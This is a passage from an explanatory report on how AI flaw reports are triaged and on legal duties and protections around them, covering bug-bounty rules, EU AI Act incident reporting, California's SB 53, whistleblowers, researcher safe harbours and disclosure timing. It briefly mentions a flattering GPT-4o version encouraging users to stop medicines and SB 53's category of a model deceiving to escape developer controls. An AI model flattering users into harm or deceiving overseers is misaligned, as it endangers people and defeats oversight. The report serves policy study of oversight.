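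Refunding the fee for valid reports would reduce that harm and weaken the deterrent only slightly. If a report takes $1 of effort and a $25 fee, and could earn $500, it needs a 5% chance of success to be worth sending when the programme refunds the fee with the reward, compared with 5.2% when it never does. But a flat fee does little to deter speculative claims on the largest rewards. When the reward is $100,000, a report that costs $26 is worth sending at a 0.026% chance of success, so speculators would still have reason to call every flaw critical.

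Programmes can also demand reproducible proof, such as a file that triggers the flaw. If preparing it takes $50 of effort, a report that would earn $500 needs a 10% chance of success to break even. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that worthless reports cannot contain a good demonstration, though he accepted that the rule might exclude some less important kinds of flaw. It could also exclude rare failures in language models and reports from ordinary users who can't reconstruct what happened.

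Staff still have to test the proof. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on one vivid report before discovering that it was entirely fabricated. The company suggests automatically replaying each demonstration on a clean copy of the product. It also warns that stronger proof may require researchers to go further into a live system, where they could reach customers' data.

Under a reputation rule, a program decides whether to accept a researcher's new reports based on their past ones. The software project Node.js set a minimum score on HackerOne after it received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its team could handle. At first newcomers could still send a few reports. From February 19, 2026, they could no longer use HackerOne and had to contact the team through a chat service, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).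 This probably reduced the team's work, but Node.js gave no figures for valid reports before and after. Such a rule could turn away good researchers, since some of the most productive researchers reporting to Google in late 2024 were newcomers.

Automated triage has the most evidence behind it, though the figures come from companies that sell the service. HackerOne's AI agents handle close to half of all reports, mainly by closing obvious spam and duplicates. HackerOne says the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts in these simple cases. In October its reviewers and agents processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackenProof lets AI sort 70% of its reports without human involvement. At 6,100 reports a month, a 1% error rate in the AI-sorted share would mean about 43 wrong decisions a month.

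Those errors could fall on researchers with unusual findings or poor written English. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it, which protects those who know to object. An average accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the agents' few mistakes include missing a critical flaw.

Caps limit how many reports a person can submit or a programme can receive. Someone who may send only three a month has reason to choose the best three, even if each takes almost no effort to write. But a personal cap also restricts the most productive researchers, and people can evade it with extra accounts unless the platform checks identities. Worthless reports can use up a programme-wide cap before a good one arrives. HackerOne has given its customers more control over volume since October, but has not published separate results for caps.

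Caps can also give maintainers time to fix valid flaws, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports for that reason. But attackers may find the same flaw while a report waits. Delay also wastes time. Of the flaws whose details Anthropic had published by September, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them.

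## Legal duties to monitor and legal protection for those who report

Most of the monitors, report forms and bounties described so far are voluntary, and companies can stop running them when the work becomes too expensive. Companies also gain little from finding faults that mainly hurt other people. The law can require a company to look for such faults and report them to someone outside the company. It also affects whether an employee or researcher who reports a fault risks a lawsuit, dismissal or a ban.

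Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include those used for decisions such as hiring or lending, and those that perform safety functions in products such as medical devices. The table covers the main European and American rules.

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger and deadline | Who sees the result | In force in December 2026? |
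|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout the system's life | The provider, and authorities that ask | Formally, but with little effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident: 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Formally, but with little effect before December 2027 |
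| AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident: 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Yes |
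| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incident: 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, from January 1, 2027 |
| FDA device reporting | Makers of medical devices | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction: 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | The FDA and, through MAUDE, the public | Yes |

### Monitoring and serious incidents in the EU

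*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from businesses that use the system. The article does not specify a statistical test, a sample size or a level of decline at which providers must act.

The original Act would have imposed a standard template for monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to give providers more flexibility, replacing that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by September 2, 2027. A provider could use that flexibility to fit the monitoring to its product, or to track only overall accuracy, which can hide a serious decline.

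Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.

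Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its exam-marking software has discriminated against one ethnic group at a university. It must report this to the authorities by March 16, or sooner if it finds that the software probably caused the problem. Its first report can be incomplete. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, because a quick repair might destroy evidence.

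Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both duties as in force since August 2, 2026. But the July amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the duties have little to apply to yet. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

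Some systems may never have to comply. Under the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model first sold in November 2027 without its maker ever having to monitor it, and the maker could keep selling copies. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker that retrains its model in response to a drift alarm would take on legal duties it could have avoided by ignoring the alarm.

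The Act also leaves many incidents to other laws. Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and they report injuries under medical device law. Few of the Act's provisions apply to cars, so a fault like Waymo's school-bus fault would fall mainly under vehicle safety law if it happened in Europe.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude already have duties under the EU AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing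 them a year later.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its ninth commitment, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report "without undue delay". A company that signs the Code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

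Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The commitment would have been relevant to the delusions that ChatGPT users described on Reddit.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have safeguards that reliably prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse". A company that ignores reports of these images therefore risks losing the right to sell its product in the EU.

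### Complaints and whistleblowers

Under *Article 85* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. People harmed by an AI system can therefore complain without waiting for its provider to report itself. The right took effect on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints only about systems supervised solely by the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. One example is a chatbot whose maker also developed the model. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says complainants must give their names. The AI Office can respond by demanding access to a system or inspecting a company's premises, even before it opens a formal investigation.

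But authorities only have to take complaints into account, and Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer. By contrast, the AI Office must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to examine a company. Complainants may also struggle to find the right authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the July amendment, names only five countries that had notified the Commission of their contact point, and three more whose choice was provisional.

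A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, not just a bad result. A rejected loan applicant who suspects a biased model can't yet rely on the high-risk requirements.

Employees may have better evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider report it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers receive confirmation within seven working days, a decision on whether the AI Office can handle the case within 14, and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

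When the Commission opened its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, it warned that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Article 87 changed that on August 2, 2026 by extending the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees, but probably not an independent researcher who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account.

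A third channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model tell the AI Office if the model's developer fails to meet its duties on matters such as documentation, cybersecurity or incident reporting, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. These companies can often identify faults in the model that their customers can't, but they depend on the developer they would be reporting.

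### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
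- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Members of the public can also report such incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but they have to describe what happened and explain why it qualifies. Few users could do this, because the company holds most of the relevant evidence. The channel seems more useful to researchers, business customers and former employees.

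SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks when they report serious dangers. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services will publish starting on January 1, 2027. Until then there is no official count of the incidents that companies or the public have reported.

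New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. The short deadline makes an early warning more likely but the reports less complete.

### American rules for medical AI

The FDA has been collecting reports for longer, although its database has none for most AI devices. Both manufacturers and hospitals have reporting duties. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Hospitals must also report serious injuries that a device may have caused to its manufacturer.

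Both duties depend on an event that someone can recognise, so a gradual loss of accuracy may never trigger them. The FDA can order manufacturers to study certain devices after release, but no general FDA rule requires them to monitor the accuracy of AI. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift.

The FDA has done more to make repairs easier. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. When it first applies, it can now include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how it will test them and their possible risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For example, a plan might let it retrain a sepsis model on each year's records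 if the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one. This makes it easier to act on a drift alarm, so a manufacturer has less reason to avoid looking for drift. But the plans are optional, and they cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw.

### How reporting duties can narrow what counts as an incident

A company that has to report incidents also decides, at least at first, whether an event counts as an incident. A report can bring an investigation, bad publicity and lawsuits, so the company has reason to read the definition narrowly. The Code of Practice leaves room for a narrow reading. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the issues the Code does not resolve.

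Suppose 50 families blame a chatbot for a relative's admission to a psychiatric hospital. The company might report 30 cases if it reports every one in which the chatbot probably contributed, but none if it waits for proof, because people in a crisis usually have other problems that could explain the admission. Neither the authority nor anyone relying on its figures would then see any incidents.

Article 73 partly guards against this by requiring a report when a causal link is reasonably likely, even if the provider hasn't proved it. The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so without other rules a provider could benefit from not looking for incidents. Article 72 removes some of that advantage by requiring providers to monitor their systems.

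California deliberately defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged some users to stop taking their medicines, but even a death from that advice would almost certainly not have qualified. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, although the danger might not appear until much later.

Under a wide definition, regulators could receive thousands of reports of minor errors and miss the serious ones, as happened to some bug bounties. The Commission tried to clarify the European definition in draft guidance published in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft sets out the conditions for a serious incident and includes a reporting template. The final version was due in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline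 still listed it as unpublished nearly a year later.

According to act legal, the Commission has also stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies a little, though a victim's lawyers could still use the facts in court if they obtained them. Public complaints are a better check, because an authority that receives 50 complaints about a product but no incident reports from its maker has good reason to question the maker.

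### Legal risks for outside researchers

A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same question as someone who wants to make one. Most developers' terms of service forbid such requests, and the software that enforces those terms may not distinguish between the two. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws.

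Shayne Longpre, who also led the work on FLARE-AI, describes the effects in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. Researchers have lost their accounts at many companies, and some fear that a company they criticise won't hire them later. Companies give explicit permission only through selective access programmes, so less prominent researchers take more of the risk. These programmes also let a company choose who examines its products.

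In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute security research done in good faith, according to CyberScoop. But federal prosecutors could change this policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing for racial bias or bad medical advice.

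Copyright law also creates uncertainty for researchers, because it forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works, including software. In 2024 the Library of Congress, which can grant exemptions, refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that researchers' main difficulty was companies' control over their own platforms rather than the ban on bypassing locks. This suggests that copyright law is a smaller danger to researchers than losing their accounts, but the decision gave them no firm protection.

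Testing whether an AI system will generate sexual images of children carries the greatest legal risk, since producing the evidence may be a crime. The July amendment to the AI Act states that its new ban should not prevent compliance tests, provided that national law offers a defence. A researcher could therefore be prosecuted in one EU country for a test that has a legal defence in another.

### Promises not to sue or ban

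A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a proposal for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from some lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm.

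A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. A doctoral student halfway through 10,000 test conversations could lose her account and have to abandon the study. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from suspension, but the objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, although this could exclude amateurs, who find some of the faults.

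Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection. Many offer partial protection. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action over security research that follows their policies, and in 2024 OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety. IBM (2025) also has a safe harbour, but defines good-faith research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Someone who found that an IBM model treated women unfairly couldn't be sure that the safe harbour applied. The 96 AI companies that Piao and colleagues found to have no reporting channel have no disclosure rules in which to make such a promise.

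On January 20, 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems, which matters because computer-misuse law depends on authorisation. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* explains that HackerOne's customers can use it alongside HackerOne's 2022 safe harbour for ordinary software. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers still have to check each company's policy before testing.

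Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) combine safe harbours with other reforms in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They propose that:

- researchers use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules on how to test
- developers run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour
- new shared infrastructure passes reports to every company and organisation that a flaw affects

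FLARE-AI, the common reporting form, puts much of the first and third proposals into practice. The second depends on the developers, who would have to accept more reports and give up a threat that protects them from embarrassment. But they would also learn of faults that researchers now keep to themselves or post online.

### When to publish a flaw

Even a researcher with legal protection may have to keep quiet, because some bounties, including OpenAI's for biological jailbreaks, require a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement is easy to justify when a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But it also stops researchers from going public, which is their main way to put pressure on a company that accepts a report and then does nothing.

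Piao and colleagues cite a team that told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models, which a single invisible character could trigger. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time. Publishing such a weakness can warn other companies' customers that the models they use may have it too, since developers rarely share reports with each other.

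The argument against publishing flaws early is that attackers can read about them too, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some people post jailbreaks on social media irresponsibly. The danger is greater when a repair takes a long time, for example because the developer has to retrain the model. If the model's weights are public, people can keep using the old version after the developer repairs the flaw.

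In software security, a common compromise is for researchers to give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Secrecy becomes less valuable as time passes because an attacker may find the flaw independently. If there is a 2% chance of this each day, the chance that it has happened is about 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. A researcher can also publish in stages, first naming the affected products and the kind of harm, then releasing the working attack once the repair is ready.

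The argument for delaying publication is much weaker when a fault causes harm without an attacker. If a lender's model rejects qualified applicants from one district, or a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, publishing the fault gives criminals little they can use, but each week of delay means more wrongful refusals or more patients at risk. A confidentiality clause written for weapons jailbreaks would therefore do more harm than good if a company applied it to every fault.
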